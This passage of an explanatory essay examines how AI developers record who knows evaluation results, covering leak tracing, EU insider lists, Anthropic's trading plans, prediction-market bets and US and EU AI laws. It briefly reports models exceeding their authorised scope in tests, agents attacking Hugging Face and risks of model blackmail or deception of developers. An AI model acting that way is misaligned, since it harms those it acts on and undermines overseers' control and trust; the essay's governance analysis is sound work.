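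These figures also depend on there being a single source who opened the files. The source may instead have heard the conclusion in a meeting, in which case everybody in the overlap could be innocent. There may also be several sources. Mills drew on more than two dozen for the article about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is possible that none of them had seen everything in it.

A developer can get better evidence by giving each reader a version with slightly different wording. If the newspaper quotes one of them, the leak traces to one reader's copy, though that reader may have shown the page to a colleague. Access times also help. Someone who downloaded both reports in the week before the story ran, with no related task, deserves a closer look than someone who was one of about 80 people to open them on the day they were released. An investigator should decide what would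 count as suspicious before seeing the names, because almost anyone's file history looks odd to a person searching it for something odd.

### Disclosures that tracing may deter

Some leaks benefit the public. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which AIWI classes as related to AI safety. AIWI is an organisation that supports insiders at AI companies who want to raise concerns. In one disclosure from April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released.

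That information let outsiders judge how far to trust the published results, and it didn't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer. Other disclosures on the list had visible effects. After an anonymous Meta employee revealed a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and Meta revised the policy. A tool like OpenAI's could presumably trace a leak of that kind well, because the story drew on a single identifiable document.

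The objection to leak tracing is that it deters people like these as well as those who would sell an exploit. It can deter employees without catching anyone, as long as they believe it might catch them. AIWI cites OpenAI's tool as a limit on what anonymity can offer. It reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, called for transparency about the tool, and that legal scholars questioned whether it was compatible with California labour law. The law protects some disclosures, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before a court can rule on whether hers is protected.

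Nobody knows how strong the deterrent is. AIWI selected its 30 cases, and no list can include the people who stayed silent. The story about OpenAI's tool came from an anonymous insider, so the tool did not deter everyone. The hospital trial offers some indirect evidence for the objection, because staff almost entirely stopped their improper access once they learned that somebody had noticed it. Those staff were invading a patient's privacy, but monitoring might also discourage an engineer who suspects that a safety report is misleading from opening the underlying results. The company would then lose a reader who might have caught the error, even if she had never intended to talk to a journalist.

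Alerts on unusual access add to this. When an engineer checks another team's results because she doubts its conclusion, her log entries look very much like a spy's.

One proposal is to give custody of the logs to someone independent of the managers a disclosure might embarrass, such as an auditor who reports to the board or an outside firm. The security team could work with a copy in which codes replace the names. If it found that reader 17 had opened both leaked reports, it would have to explain to the custodian why it needed the name. The six innocent people in the overlap would remain anonymous unless other evidence implicated them.

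The codes give only partial protection. If the list has only a dozen readers, the security team could often guess who reader 17 was from the hours she worked or the other files she opened. The company would also pay the custodian, who might be reluctant to refuse a large client. If somebody has leaked a working exploit, the company can't wait three days for a decision, so it needs a way to get a name at once and justify the request afterwards.

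Limits on searches address the problem more directly. A developer could require a written reason and a second person's approval for each search, confine it to particular files and dates, and exclude messages to regulators, the board and the company's own reporting channels. The search tool should keep its own log, which the custodian reads. Without these limits, a manager could ask the AI which employee has been talking to a regulator.

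The most important limit on searching the logs is the kind of leak that justifies it. Tracing is easiest to defend for exploits, pathogen details and test questions, where disclosure does direct harm and rarely tells the public anything it needs to know. Tracing these leaks is also most likely to succeed, because nobody remembers an exploit word for word, so the source must have had the file. The conclusion that a model failed its test is more often of public interest, and hundreds of people may know it without appearing in the log. I think a developer should therefore not search its logs for the source of a leaked conclusion, except where someone may have traded on it.

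The developer would still decide which category a leak belonged to, and a company embarrassed by a leak could find grounds to call it hazardous. An outside custodian could check these decisions and publish how many searches the company requested each year, for what kinds of leak, and how many the custodian refused. OpenAI has not published such figures for its tool, or any rules on who may use it.

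## Listing the people who know a result

If somebody trades on the news that a model failed a safety test, the developer has to find out who knew about the failure at the time. It can't rely on its access log alone. In the invented example, the log lists the 120 people who opened the report, but not the product manager who heard the result in a launch meeting. It also lists employee 652, who opened the file by mistake and closed it four seconds later without reading anything.

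An insider list records who knows a result, and when and why they learned it. It should include the product manager but can leave out employee 652. The most detailed rules for compiling one come from European securities law, which lawmakers wrote with takeovers and profit warnings in mind rather than AI tests.

### What EU law requires

*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the Market Abuse Regulation, bans people from trading on inside information or disclosing it unlawfully. Article 18, which the EU's Listing Act amended in 2024, requires a company to keep an insider list if it has requested or approved trading in its shares or bonds on a market in a member state. Anyone acting on the company's behalf, such as a law firm, must keep a list too. Each list must cover everyone who works for the organisation and has access to inside information, including outside advisers. The organisation must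 update the list promptly and give it to the regulator on request.

Under Article 18, the list must give at least each person's identity, the reason they are on the list, the date and time they obtained access, and the date the company drew up the list. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1291* (2026) turns this into a template and adds work telephone numbers, the person's function, the time their access ended, and a national identification number or date of birth. The company must keep the list in electronic form, restrict who can open it, and keep earlier versions accessible. An investigator can therefore compare versions to see whether somebody changed the time on an entry.

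Companies have had to use this template since July 5, 2026. It extends to everyone a lighter format that used to apply only to some smaller companies. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, consulted on the change in April 2025 but did not analyse its costs and benefits, because it thought this would be disproportionate to the expected effect. The reform therefore provides no evidence on how well either format works. The United Kingdom has not matched this change in its own version of the rules, according to Arthur Cox's *EU MAR reforms* (2026), so a company listed in both places now has to meet two sets of requirements.

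The list has a separate section for each piece of inside information. A company that is negotiating a merger and has found a serious fault in its product needs two sections, even if many of the same people appear in both. Each section opens with the time when the company identified the information and a description of it.

People who have access to all inside information at all times can go into a permanent section instead, and the company then leaves them out of the sections for individual events. This saves work, but an investigator has to remember to add their names to the list for each event. At an AI developer that follows need-to-know, the permanent section should be almost empty. Even the chief executive wouldn't qualify if the company kept some results from her. Storage administrators might qualify, although few companies would think of them as insiders.

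If an outside firm has access, the company lists one contact person there, and the firm lists its own staff. An evaluator such as METR would be in a similar position to a law firm if the developer were an EU-listed company. If the outside firm keeps its list properly, the record extends to people the developer's access log doesn't cover.

Article 18 refers to people who "have access" to inside information, which is not quite the same as knowing it. Read literally, it could cover all 200 people with permission to open the report in the invented example, including those who never did. It would also cover employee 652. The template also asks when each person ceased to have access, but an engineer whose file permission expires on Friday still knows on Saturday that the model failed. If a conclusion can be stated in one sentence, a sensible company would treat access to it as ending only when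 the news becomes public or stops mattering.

The company must also take all reasonable steps to get each person on the list to acknowledge their legal duties in writing, and to make sure they know the penalties. The signature is a promise about future conduct and doesn't prove that the person knew anything. Somebody who receives the notice asking for this acknowledgement by mistake can object and have the entry corrected. The notice should refer to the matter by a neutral code name so that it doesn't reveal the news.

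The company must keep the list for at least five years after drawing it up or updating it, but it may keep a person's data for no more than five years after that person comes off the list. Suppose an adviser comes off the list on November 20, 2026, and the company next updates it on March 1, 2027. The company must keep the updated list until at least March 1, 2032, but must delete the adviser's data from the earlier versions by November 20, 2031.

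A Merkle tree makes it easier to delete one name from an old tamper-evident record. To remove an adviser, the company deletes the adviser's entry and the random number used to compute its fingerprint, but keeps the fingerprint, so an auditor can still check everyone else's entries against the old root.

### Lists that are too long, late or wrong

The European Commission wants regulators to be able to connect insiders with the people behind suspicious trades. A list that is too long makes this harder. Suppose the company in the invented example has listed shares, and 2% of its staff, or 60 people, sell some in the week before it announces that it has cancelled the launch, but none of them is trading on the result.

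| People on the list | Sellers on the list by chance |
|---|---|
| 130 | 2.6 |
| 600 (everyone who works on or near evaluations) | 12 |
| 3,000 (all staff) | 60 |

With the shortest list, a regulator has two or three innocent people to question, but with the longest it has 60 and learns nothing from the list. Compliance officers still have good reason to add names, because nobody is likely to blame them for including an extra person, while someone they leave out might turn out to be the culprit. Over-long lists also make the acknowledgement less effective, because staff who sign one every week stop reading them.

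Late entries also make it harder to establish when someone learned a result. If the product manager sold shares on November 5, it matters a great deal whether she heard the result on November 4 or November 6. A compliance officer who compiles the list three weeks later has to rely on people's memories, and the product manager now has an interest in remembering the later date. Calendar invitations and chat messages can settle some cases, but it's better for each meeting's organiser to send in the attendees' names the same day.

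A tidy list can also be wrong. If 40 entries have the same access time, somebody probably added a whole team when the project began, whether or not its members had learned the result. An entry that gives "project team" as the reason also doesn't show that the person knew the result. An auditor can check a few entries by asking those people how they learned the result and comparing their answers with the list.

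### How American companies manage without one

The EU's rules don't currently cover the two developers that matter most here. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in New York on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That listing alone does not bring the company under Article 18. OpenAI is not listed and has postponed its offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

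American law punishes insider trading but has no general equivalent of Article 18. Companies rely mainly on their own trading policies. Most let ordinary staff trade for a few weeks after each set of quarterly results and then close the window, according to 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese article relaying a report from The Information. The closed period is called a blackout period. Many companies also require pre-clearance, in which senior staff ask the legal department for permission before each trade.

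A narrower rule of this kind in the same EU regulation bars directors and top executives from trading during the 30 calendar days before a half-year or annual financial report, with certain exceptions.

A blackout period is much easier to run than a list because it needs only a calendar. It works well for profits, because everyone knows when they will be reported, but safety tests follow no such timetable. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities on a night in early August, and a listed company in that position might well have had its trading window open.

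The company can then impose a special blackout on the people who know, but it first has to find out who they are. Pre-clearance also depends on this information, because a lawyer's approval of an engineer's sale is a weak check if the lawyer doesn't know that the engineer sat in the meeting about the failed test. So American companies also need something like an insider list, at least for unexpected events, even though no general rule specifies what it should contain.

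Anthropic has chosen an unusual way to avoid this. After two early opportunities to sell, most of its staff must use 10b5-1 plans, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. In such a plan, named after a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, an employee sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and can't immediately change them when news arrives. Companies typically use these plans only for top executives and some finance and legal staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*. Only 13% of the large companies in the S&P 100 index require or encourage even their directors and officers to trade solely through them, according to a law firm's figures that 董 cites.

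Employees can set up a plan to sell shares only during five-day windows around the quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, according to IT之家's *卖股票必须提前 30 天写书面计划*. The SEC's minimum wait for ordinary staff is 30 days. These details come from press reports that draw on a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees.

Anthropic reportedly adopted the policy partly to keep information flowing freely inside the company now that it has public shareholders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks at length to all staff twice a month and writes frankly on Slack. If staff can't act quickly on what they hear, managers have less reason to restrict what they can see, including evaluation results. But about 5,300 people can no longer freely choose when to sell.

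The plans reduce the need for an insider list but don't remove it, because a plan protects an employee only if she had no inside information when she set it up. If employees can set up plans only in four five-day windows, the company needs to know who has inside information on about 20 days a year instead of every trading day. On those days, it still needs to know this for nearly everyone.

The 60-day wait doesn't help when information stays secret for longer than that. Anthropic closed the gap in its bioweapon filters in April 2026 and disclosed it in August. The company had no listed shares then, but if it had, an engineer who knew about the gap could have set up a trading plan in early May, waited 60 days and sold in July, weeks before the public found out. The company would have had to stop her from making the plan, and it could have done that only if somebody had recorded that she knew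 about the gap.

The two early opportunities to sell are also exempt from the plans. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the prospectus allowed sales of up to 316 million existing shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83. Other holders had to wait longer, up to 365 days for the co-founders and the largest shareholders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These restrictions, called lock-ups, mainly protect the share price from many holders selling at once, and they do little against insider trading once they end.

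SEC rules require listed companies to file their insider trading policies with their annual reports. Anthropic's first annual report is due in 2027, so outsiders should be able to read its policy then. The policy would be worth checking for any mention of safety tests.

### When a failed test becomes inside information

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had no listed shares, but if it had, when would the test results have become inside information?

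Article 7 of the EU regulation defines inside information as precise, non-public information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities and would be likely to affect the price of those securities significantly if published. The American test is whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of information about an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

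Invented numbers can show how the American test applies in the weeks before a decision like OpenAI's. Suppose that shelving the model would cut the share price by 4%, and that before the model is tested, both investors and staff put the chance of shelving at 5%. The effect of each new piece of information on the share price is the rise in that chance multiplied by 4%.

| What staff know | Chance that the company shelves the model | Expected fall in the share price |
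|---|---|---|
| The model exceeded its authority in one test run | 7% | 0.08% |
| Analysts have confirmed a pattern | 40% | 1.4% |
| Leaders are discussing whether to shelve it | 70% | 2.6% |
| Leaders have decided to shelve it | 100% | 3.8% |

Neither legal test sets a percentage, but 0.08% is surely too little and 3.8% is probably enough. In December, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. A 1.4% fall from that would be worth $17.5 billion. A careful company would therefore open its insider list when the analysts confirmed the pattern, well before the leaders met. Many companies would be more used to listing bankers, but the first people on this list would be those who ran and analysed the tests.

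HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR* explains that since June 5, 2026, an EU-listed company has had to announce only the final event of a drawn-out process, not the intermediate steps. In this example, the company could stay silent until it decided to shelve the model. But an intermediate step can still be inside information, so the people who know about it may not trade and still belong on the list. Because companies can now keep such information secret for longer, a record of who knows it is more useful.

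Investors might not care about a result. They may already expect some models to fail, or think that the next one will arrive in two months anyway. If so, the 4% in the example is too high, and even the final decision might not meet the legal test. Most evaluation results probably fall short of the test for this reason, including many that are very hazardous. For example, a transcript with details of a pathogen could do terrible harm but contain nothing that helps an investor predict next year's revenue.

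Anthropic would find it hard to deny that some safety results matter to investors. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's prospectus lists uncertainty over how it will prevent its models from causing harm as an investment risk, and mentions possible blackmail by uncontrolled models. A specific finding that its next model behaves in one of these ways could well be material. Good results can be material too, because if investors expect a delay and the model passes, staff who know this could profit by buying shares.

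An unlisted developer's results can also move the price of other companies' shares. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that news of the possible delay hit SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, as well as some banks. An OpenAI employee who knew about the plan beforehand could have sold SoftBank shares. Such a trade is risky under American law, because in 2024 the SEC won a jury verdict against an employee of the drug company Medivation who had used news about his employer to buy options in a competitor.

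Insider lists are a poor way to catch this. SoftBank would list its own staff and advisers, but Article 18 doesn't require OpenAI to list anybody, because it isn't publicly traded. An OpenAI employee who knew the result would therefore not be on either company's required list. A developer that wants to close this gap has to keep a list voluntarily and record which publicly traded partners, suppliers and investors a result might affect.

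### Betting on a release date

Staff can profit from a result without owning shares by betting on a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay a fixed amount, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens. Some contracts concern AI companies. Zvi used prediction markets to estimate that news of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had lowered the company's value by about 4%, when its shares weren't yet trading.

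Safety results can affect the value of contracts on narrow questions much more than they affect share prices. Suppose traders can bet on whether OpenAI will release a certain model by the end of October, and "No" costs 5 cents because they put the chance of a delay at 5%. In the table above, news that analysts had confirmed a pattern raised the chance of shelving to 40%. That would lower the share price by 1.4% but make the "No" contract worth 40 cents, eight times its original price. Once the leaders had decided to shelve the model, the contract would be worth nearly 20 times its original price.

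Many more people have information they could sell than have inside information in the legal sense. A release date, a model's name or a benchmark score may not matter to shareholders but may still decide a bet. The insider list for a failed test might have 130 names, while several hundred people may know enough to win money betting on the launch date.

In February 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee over the use of confidential information on prediction markets. This was separate from the three dismissals reported in October over the handling of sensitive information. The dismissal shows that OpenAI treats such bets as a breach of its own rules, which a company can enforce without proving a crime.

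Unusual Whales, a firm that analyses trading data, flagged 77 positions in markets about OpenAI as suspicious. That doesn't show that any particular trader had inside information. A new account that bets heavily just before an announcement and wins may belong to an employee, or equally to someone who followed the public clues, heard a rumour or was lucky. Anyone who searches past trades for well-timed winners will find some, because the traders who bet just as boldly and lost don't stand out.

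The 77 flagged positions alone don't show how many to expect by chance. That depends on the total number of positions and how often an honest one looks suspicious. If, for illustration, there were 20,000 positions and 0.3% of honest ones looked suspicious, chance would account for about 60 of the 77, leaving about 17 to explain. Each flagged position would then have a 22% chance of being improper. If the rate were 0.1%, chance would account for only about 20, and the probability that a flagged position was improper would rise to 74%, so about one accusation in four would still be false.

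Trading data alone also can't link the 77 positions to OpenAI's staff. One person can hold several accounts, and someone trading on inside knowledge might be a supplier, a journalist or an employee's brother. A developer with an insider list could check whether anyone on it had admitted to holding one of the accounts or had used one on a company laptop, but it could rarely do more unless the trading platform supplied a name.

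The law is less settled for these bets than for shares. The EU's regulation covers financial instruments traded on European venues, and other instruments whose price depends on or affects the price of those. It might cover a bet on Anthropic's share price if the shares also traded in Europe. It probably would not cover a bet on when an unlisted company will release a model.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates event contracts as derivatives. Its Rule 180.1 bans deception in connection with them, and can apply to someone who secretly trades on an employer's confidential information in breach of a duty. The employer doesn't have to be a listed company, so the rule could cover OpenAI's staff. It would be much harder to apply to an anonymous account on a market outside the US.

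A developer can avoid most of these questions by forbidding staff to bet on its own models, its competitors' models and anything else they learn about through work. A complete ban is easier to follow than one that depends on whether an employee thinks her information is confidential. Outside evaluators need the same rule, especially those that test unreleased models for several companies. The ban should also cover tips to friends and family, though a company has little chance of detecting them.

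### A list for the invented example

The company in the invented example can now draw up its list for R-0417, the report on the failed test. It starts with the 120 people in the access log and removes nine, including employee 652, who closed the file within seconds and confirmed that they read nothing. That leaves 111. On November 4, an analyst presented the result to 30 people at the launch meeting, and the company adds the 18 who had never opened the report. It also sent the report to an outside evaluator, which it lists as one contact person, bringing the total to 130 entries.

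If the company had to follow Article 18 and read "access" literally, its list would grow to 209 people: the 200 who had permission to open the report, the eight of the 18 people from the meeting who didn't, and the contact person. The cautious solution is to keep one list of all 209, with an extra column for how each person learned the result, and to mark the 79 who apparently didn't. A regulator would then have the name of everyone the law might cover, and an investigator could start with the other 130.

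Four of the entries might look like this. The columns follow the EU template but omit telephone and identification numbers, and the last column is not in the template.

| Person | Function and reason | Obtained access (UTC) | Ceased | In the access log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 412 | Analyst, worked out the result | November 2, 16:40 | November 20, 13:00 | Yes, from November 3 |
| Employee 218 | Engineer, repairing the safeguards | November 3, 14:05 | November 20, 13:00 | Yes |
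| Employee 731 | Product manager, attended the launch meeting | November 4, 10:30 | November 20, 13:00 | No |
| Contact person at the evaluator | Received the report for an outside opinion | November 5, 09:15 | November 20, 13:00 | Only the sending of the file |

Employee 412 knew the result a day before her first entry in the log because she had worked it out from the transcripts before anyone wrote the report. If she had sold shares on the morning of November 3, the log would have suggested that she didn't yet know the result. The company should therefore start the insider list when the finding begins to emerge, without waiting for a document.

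All four entries end when the company announces that it has postponed the launch because of the test. Employee 218 could open the file until November 30, but the conclusion was public by then. Her access to the technical details stays restricted under the ordinary rules, which are unrelated to share prices.

The heading of this section of the list should be neutral, as in the access log, such as "Matter R-0417". The list also has to include the person who maintains it and anyone who received a summary from an AI agent. The agent itself does not have to be listed, because the law concerns persons.

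Each analyst and meeting organiser should report new names the same day, and the owner of the result should compare the list with the access log every week. The owner should ask about anyone who appears in the log but not on the list, and about any listed engineer who was supposed to read the report but never opened it. An engineer who hears that the launch has slipped and guesses why will appear in neither record, and the company can at best estimate how many such people there are.

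## Why organisations keep accurate records, and why they may not

The insider list for R-0417 will be accurate only if several people do small, dull tasks on time. An analyst has to report that she worked out the result a day before anyone wrote it down, and the organiser of the launch meeting has to send in 30 names. Neither gains much from doing so. If the company later releases the model and it causes harm, the entries they supplied will show which managers knew it had failed a test.

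### What a company gains and loses

Some records are compulsory, and a company that expects an audit has another reason to keep them in order. A company can also use accurate records to defend its staff. Suppose a newspaper claims that the chief executive read the report on the failed test before he promised the model to a customer. If an outside evaluator holds the log's fingerprints, the company can show that the log first recorded him opening the report a day after the promise.

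Records also let a company learn from its mistakes. Anthropic found the fourth of its evaluation incidents seven months late, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* justifies recording information in advance on the grounds that it may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a developer notices a serious incident.

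However, keeping records takes staff time. If each of the 130 entries on the insider list takes ten minutes to establish and check, the whole list takes about 22 hours. It also slows work, because an engineer repairing a safeguard has to stop and explain why she needs a file.

Lawyers worry more about court, because in an American civil case the other side can demand relevant documents. A message reading "we all know the safeguards don't work" does far more damage than the same words spoken in a corridor. Federal court rules let a judge penalise a company for losing electronic records it should have preserved once it expected a lawsuit, but generally not for never having written something down. A cautious manager can therefore avoid trouble by phoning instead of writing, without falsifying anything.

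Knowing about an incident can also create a duty to report it. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The new Illinois law gives a developer 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that doesn't read its logs may not trigger any of these deadlines. Anthropic's transcripts contained evidence of a break-in for about three months before the company looked at them, and a deadline of this kind would probably have run from the day it looked.

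Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that a company has a reason to skip a risk assessment or do it badly if it has to report only when it has carried one out and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. California's law comes close to this, since it requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A large developer must also publish and follow an approach to assessing that risk, so it can't easily skip the assessment, but it decides how demanding the assessment is.

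### What current law covers

The Code's safety chapter asks for more detail about test results than the American state laws do. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also track the key decisions in their risk assessments and keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

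Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, with all the results relevant to its systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples give the office some idea of what a test was like, but there is only about a 0.5% chance that they include behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts. The office can ask for more, though it would need a reason to suspect that five weren't enough.

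The Code contains almost nothing about who may read those results. Its measures against insider threats include background checks on staff who might get access to unreleased model parameters, training in recognising such threats, isolated environments for models, and checks for tampering with training data. Signatories must also review at least every six months which people and programs can access the parameters. Its general rules on passwords and intrusion detection would protect evaluation files along with everything else on the network, but no measure specifically requires a log of who opened a result.

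One clause bars signatory developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission, if doing so would undermine the tests. This keeps the developer from learning the questions, but it may leave the evaluator with the only full record of the tests.

The Code is voluntary and sets no fines, but the EU's AI Act does. The Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. For a developer with worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

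California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. They may redact a document only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

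The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it also gives an executive who repeats a wrong figure from a badly kept record a better defence than one who gives a wrong figure despite having accurate records. A court could still find it unreasonable to have relied on a badly kept record.

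SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to restrict developers' reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. It doesn't require developers to restrict access to the underlying results in the same way.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Kodama and Chen quote the clause, which applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. The clause doesn't mention losing the unredacted text, though a court might decide that a redacted document doesn't comply without it. The penalty for breaking a framework also gives developers a reason to promise little. The state can seek a fine for a gap in a developer's access log if the framework says that the developer logs every opening of a restricted result, but not if the framework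 doesn't mention logs.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's. Developers that redact their reports must justify the redactions and keep records of them, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act includes a section on rulemaking, so regulators might later specify which records they expect.

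Illinois went further by requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The auditor would therefore look at how the developer reports its test results, but would have little reason to examine access logs unless the developer's framework mentioned them.

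Penalties in Illinois include a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The statement lists the company's addresses, owners and contacts, so this fine does not depend on whether the company's test records are accurate.

| Rules | Test results | Who had access to them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Yes, in detail | No specific duty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the Act |
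| California SB 53 | Published summaries | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Published summaries | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published summaries, with an annual audit | Only if the developer's framework covers it | Includes $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |

The state laws may not cover even serious incidents during tests. All three laws define the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three kinds require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think that, under these definitions, OpenAI arguably had no duty to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Code would probably have covered the attack, because it lists cyberattacks among the incidents to report within five days. But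 the attack happened in July, weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules.

OpenAI published an account anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. So a developer that reads its logs carefully and publishes what it finds can look worse than a careless competitor.

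Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how many people have access to internal models and to report every case of staff breaking security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. A company that leaves out a type of evidence should explain why, because otherwise regulators can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Companies would report every three months and send an update within 14 days if new facts undermined their argument that their internal use of the models was safe.

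A developer could apply the same scheme to evaluation results. It might tell a regulator that 200 people could open R-0417, that 120 did, and that two of them broke the rules. But the regulator couldn't check the figure of 120 without the log. Delaney and colleagues concede that reporting is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess it.

### When accuracy pays

A simple model shows how these incentives combine. Suppose a company cares only about money and is deciding whether to keep an accurate record. Accuracy pays when

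aF + b ≥ c + l

Here a is the chance that somebody discovers a false or missing record, and F is the sanction if they do. b is the record's value to the company, c is the cost of keeping it, and l is the extra legal exposure it creates. The left side is what the company gains from accuracy, including the sanction it avoids, and the right side is what accuracy costs.

Suppose that b is $0.2 million, c is $0.4 million and l is $0.5 million, which are invented values. The record then costs the company $0.7 million more than it is worth, so the expected sanction has to be at least $0.7 million to make up the difference. The sanctions in the table are the legal maximums, treating a euro as a dollar.

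| Sanction | Where it applies | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California, or a first violation in New York | 70% |
| $3 million | Later violations in New York | 23% |
| $15 million | EU, for a developer with sales of up to €500 million | 5% |
| $600 million | EU, for a developer with sales of €20 billion | 0.1% |

A 70% chance of discovery is implausibly high for most internal records. METR, for example, knew about the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic told it. On these figures, the American fines alone would not be enough to make a purely selfish company keep an accurate record, but the European fines could be, even if discovery were rare.

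Lawmakers could also reduce the extra legal exposure instead of raising fines. Removing it entirely would cut the shortfall from $0.7 million to $0.2 million, and a $1 million fine would then need only a 20% chance of discovery to cover it. With the exposure still in place, the fine would have to be $3.5 million at the same chance of discovery. The Code takes a small step towards reducing the exposure by recognising that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California also helps a little by exempting developers' reports to the state from its public records law, though a plaintiff could still demand the company's own files.

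A company can also make the record more useful to itself. If the owner of a result could use the access log to find people who already understood it and could help with a repair, b would rise. If b were $0.9 million, the company would keep the log even without fines.

The model treats the company as one decision-maker, but individuals keep the records. A product manager who hopes for a bonus may gain from a missing entry and will not pay the company's fine. She may, however, face up to 20 years in prison under American law if she falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation. The model also leaves out people who record the truth out of habit or professional pride, who may well be the majority.

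The chance of discovery also varies. A false entry has to agree with calendars, chat messages and other people's memories, so it becomes harder to sustain as more people are involved. A missing entry is safer for the company because an investigator first has to prove that something happened. The penalty is also uncertain, because courts may impose less than the maximum or count several violations. If a false claim appeared in four quarterly summaries and each counted separately, California's maximum would be $4 million, and the chance of discovery needed to deter the company would fall to 18%.

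Reputation could matter more than any of these fines, especially for Anthropic now that its shares are listed. But the largest omission is harm to other people. A record that stops the release of a dangerous model might be worth billions of dollars to the public but only $0.2 million to the company. Even if the company calculates its own interests correctly, it will therefore tend to keep fewer records than the public wants.

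### Unrecorded messages on Wall Street

American finance is a test case for heavy fines over missing records. Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep their business communications for at least three years. Investment advisers have a similar duty. The rule allows text messages, but a firm can't keep those its staff send on WhatsApp from their own phones.

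In December 2021, the SEC fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million for failing to preserve employees' messages about its business. From at least January 2018 to November 2020, employees had sent these messages by personal email, text and WhatsApp. Those employees included managing directors and other supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the record-keeping rule. The missing messages also affected other cases, because the firm had often not searched employees' personal devices when it answered the SEC's subpoenas.

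The SEC then pursued the rest of the industry. In September 2022, it announced penalties of $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and by early 2025 it had charged more than 100 firms, with total penalties above $2 billion. These sums are large compared with any penalty in the American AI laws, but small relative to the size of the banks. JPMorgan's $125 million penalty was about 0.1% of the group's revenue for the year.

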